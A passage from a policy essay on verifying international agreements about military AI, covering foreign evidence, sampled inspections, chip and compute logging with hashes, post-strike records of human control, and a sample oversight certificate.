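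It also helps if governments are used to reporting more than they must. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes an IAEA scheme under which states volunteer extra information, sometimes monthly or quarterly instead of once a year. An official could include a correction in such a routine report without it looking like a confession.

### Evidence from abroad

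A foreign government can give a leader evidence privately, as the British and American ambassadors did in Moscow in 1990. This takes little effort and does not humiliate the leader, but in Moscow the officials who ran the weapons programme helped to write the replies. The approach would work better if the leader passed the evidence to an inspector general and promised an answer by a fixed date. The foreign government will probably hold back some details to protect its spies, which makes it easier for guilty officials to dispute the evidence.

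With autonomous weapons, foreigners may have evidence that the leader lacks. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests examining drones that crash or that an enemy shoots down. A recovered drone that cannot receive remote commands very probably operated on its own, and one without a chip designed for AI probably could not have done so. Very fast reactions and very large numbers of drones in the air are weaker signs of autonomy. Military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and an enemy has a motive to fake the findings, so the leader would want his own experts to see the wreck.

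Foreign inspectors could also visit a sample of sites. Suppose a country declares 40 sites and 4 of them contain something hidden. Inspectors who pick 4 sites at random have about a 36 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the bad ones, and if they pick 10 the chance is about 70 per cent. If the host picks the sites, as Biopreparat did before the visits of January 1991, the chance may be zero. Sampling declared sites would not reveal a site missing from the declaration.

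Governments bargain hard over the number of inspections. In 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered the Americans three a year to check for underground nuclear tests, but they wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests.

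Strict inspection has mostly arisen when two rivals had equal reason to demand it. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The American–Soviet START I treaty on nuclear weapons scored highest, at 58.69, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that states rarely ask for a special inspection of a country with a powerful ally. They suggest that unusual readings from monitoring equipment should trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

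### Chips and training runs

Most technical proposals for AI agreements deal with training, the process of building an AI model from data. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips and several months, so it is fairly hard to hide.

A state would first declare its hardware. Krawec proposes an inventory modelled on the itemised lists of nuclear material that states send to the IAEA, but thinks this would be hard to carry out because no international body has the power to demand one. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the rough location of future chips could also be verified from how quickly they respond to signals from servers in known places. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow and a developer may be able to spread one training run across many sites.

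Inspectors would then check what the chips had done. The operator would keep a log, and the inspectors would rerun some of the logged work on computers that both sides trusted. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and the inspectors confirm what 6.5 million of them were for. The remaining 0.7 million would be too few for a forbidden run that needed 5 million. But the operator could save up unexplained hours and finish the run in eight months, or eight such sites could do it together in one month. (These numbers are invented.)

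The log is useful only if nobody can rewrite it. The usual protection is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the code, and nobody can work back from the code to the contents. An operator who hands over a hash of the log every day commits to a record but can keep its contents secret until later.

To find undeclared work, Baker and colleagues suggest using interviews, intelligence, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and meters that compare the power a site uses with the work it reports. They expect determined governments to get round the devices until researchers solve a long list of technical problems. Harack, Trager and colleagues estimate in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a crash programme could cover a few important data centres in about a year, and broader coverage would take one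 to three years of intense work.

Even then, the results would show how much computing went into a model, but not how capable or dangerous it was. Daley notes that better algorithms get more out of the same computing, and that newer models can gain abilities by reasoning for longer when people use them, without another training run. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, objects more broadly that counting and capping suit weapons, but AI is a general-purpose technology. This is a fair criticism of agreements to limit AI, but it matters less for a certificate of oversight because the certificate wouldn't impose any limits.

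### Judgement over a strike

These checks would reveal very little about whether a person exercised judgement over a strike. A drone's software can run on hardware small enough for the drone to carry, which is far less than the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues would monitor. An operator can also approve a bad target using a model whose developer obeyed every rule on training. Harack and colleagues expect that after five years of serious effort, governments could verify compliance with rules on data centres, but could do so only to a limited extent for rules on AI weapons.

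*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) proposes checking attacks after they happen, because a weapon's owner can change its software after an inspection. The control station for a remotely operated weapon would record what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the names of the operator and the responsible commander. The weapon would keep its own record. The armed forces would hold both records and give an international body only the hashes. Some months later, that body would choose attacks at random, ask for the original records and check them against the hashes. Altmann, a physicist, thinks the extra cost would be negligible because armed forces already record remote attacks.

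These records could prove that a person was connected to the weapon and gave the command before it fired, and they would show how many seconds the operator had. They could not show whether he thought about the target or just pressed the button. Governments also disagree on what he should have done. The United States argues that concentrating on "control" would obscure the real problems, according to the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025).

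Altmann's scheme covers only weapons that people operate remotely, but the same method could work for software that suggests targets, by recording each suggestion, what the reviewer opened and how long the review took. Random checks would at least show whether failures were rare or routine. If reviewers rushed 1 per cent of targets, a random sample of 20 records would contain no rushed reviews about four times in five. If they rushed 60 per cent, the sample would contain about 12 rushed reviews on average.

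### When the leadership is misinformed

Most of these proposals treat the state as a single actor. Harack and colleagues call the two sides the Prover and the Verifier, and both Baker's and Scher's groups prepare for a government determined to cheat. The proposals do recognize some divisions within the state, since whistleblowers are useful only if they disagree with their superiors. Daley notes that laboratories, cloud companies and intelligence agencies have different secrets and incentives. But the proposals generally assume that leaders know what their country is hiding.

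If leaders do not know that a declaration is false, they need the inspection results as much as other governments do. Inspectors should therefore send their findings to the leader's own auditor as well as to those governments. A discrepancy should lead first to a question with a deadline, and to an accusation only if the answer is poor.

The records also need protection from the officials who make them. A hash can show only whether a record has changed since the hash was calculated, so it cannot reveal that a ministry entered false data in the first place. An office outside the programme should install the recording equipment and control access to it. If that office also deposited the hashes with an international body, officials could not rewrite the logs undetected before their own leader saw them. An honest leader might want these safeguards even if no rival had asked for them.

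### Better monitoring and better spying

Armed forces object that inspectors would learn their secrets. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models this objection mathematically. In the model, a state must be open enough for its rival to catch it cheating, but not so open that the rival would gain by using what it had learned to attack or outbuild it. An agreement that relies on inspections is possible only if some level of openness meets both conditions. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides in the model could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

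Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict in real negotiations. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared revealing its military weaknesses. The most successful agreements of the period covered large warships, which rivals could monitor by spying. They also cite Iraq, where Saddam's fear of being overthrown explains some but not all of the obstruction.

Military AI is a hard case on this account, because armed forces keep it alongside other secrets and it closely resembles civilian software. Daley argues that better monitoring could make things worse. Records showing when chips were available could also reveal how reliable a country's computers were, and a rival could store the records and learn more from them later with better AI. The inspected state would then share less, its rival would have more doubts and demand more access, and the fear of spying would grow.

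Daley proposes designing the monitoring to reveal only whether the state is complying, and letting the inspected state verify what the inspectors collected and kept. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government. Altmann relies on delay. The armed forces would hand over the originals only when they no longer mattered to the fighting, and a spy could learn nothing useful from the hashes before then. The originals might still reveal how good a drone's cameras were.

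A third possibility is for national auditors to see everything and for foreign governments to receive only the auditors' signed conclusions and the hashes. This avoids most of the conflict between openness and security, but foreign governments would have to trust the auditors. It seems a sensible place to start, and two rivals that both wanted more assurance could later add random checks of each other's old records.

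### A specimen certificate

Suppose an invented country wants to reassure its neighbours about its targeting software. The president could simply give an assurance, or the government could issue something more like the certificate on the right.

| | Bare assurance | Specimen certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "All our military AI is under human oversight." | From 1 January to 30 June, a named operator approved each of the 4,120 attacks that our forces made using the three targeting systems listed in the annex. |
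| Exclusions | None | Ship defences in automatic mode, two classified systems, and any software that a unit installed without telling the ministry. |
| Evidence | None | The inspector general drew 200 attacks at random from records whose hashes an independent office had deposited abroad each day. In 9 of the 200, the operator had less than the required 60 seconds. |
| Signers | The president | Unit commanders, for the approvals. The head of testing, for the 60-second minimum. The inspector general, for the sample and for having had access to every compartment. The president, for having read the inspector general's full report. |
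| Corrections | None | The ministry will report any error within 30 days of finding it. |

The specimen discloses failures, so a neighbour can estimate how common they were. Nine out of 200 is 4.5 per cent, and allowing for sampling error, the true figure is probably between 2 and 8 per cent, or very roughly 100 to 340 attacks. The bare assurance provides no basis for such an estimate, and the president who gave it might know no more than the neighbours did.

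Each person signs only for what they are in a position to know. If a commander lied about the approvals, the inspector general might notice it in the sample. The president does not vouch for the attacks, but he can no longer claim that nobody told him about the rushed ones.

The specimen certificate could still mislead, and a neighbour should look hardest at its exclusions. If the two classified systems it leaves out had made most of the country's attacks, the certificate would be nearly worthless even if every line were true. The inspector general should therefore also state what share of all the country's AI-assisted attacks the certificate covers.
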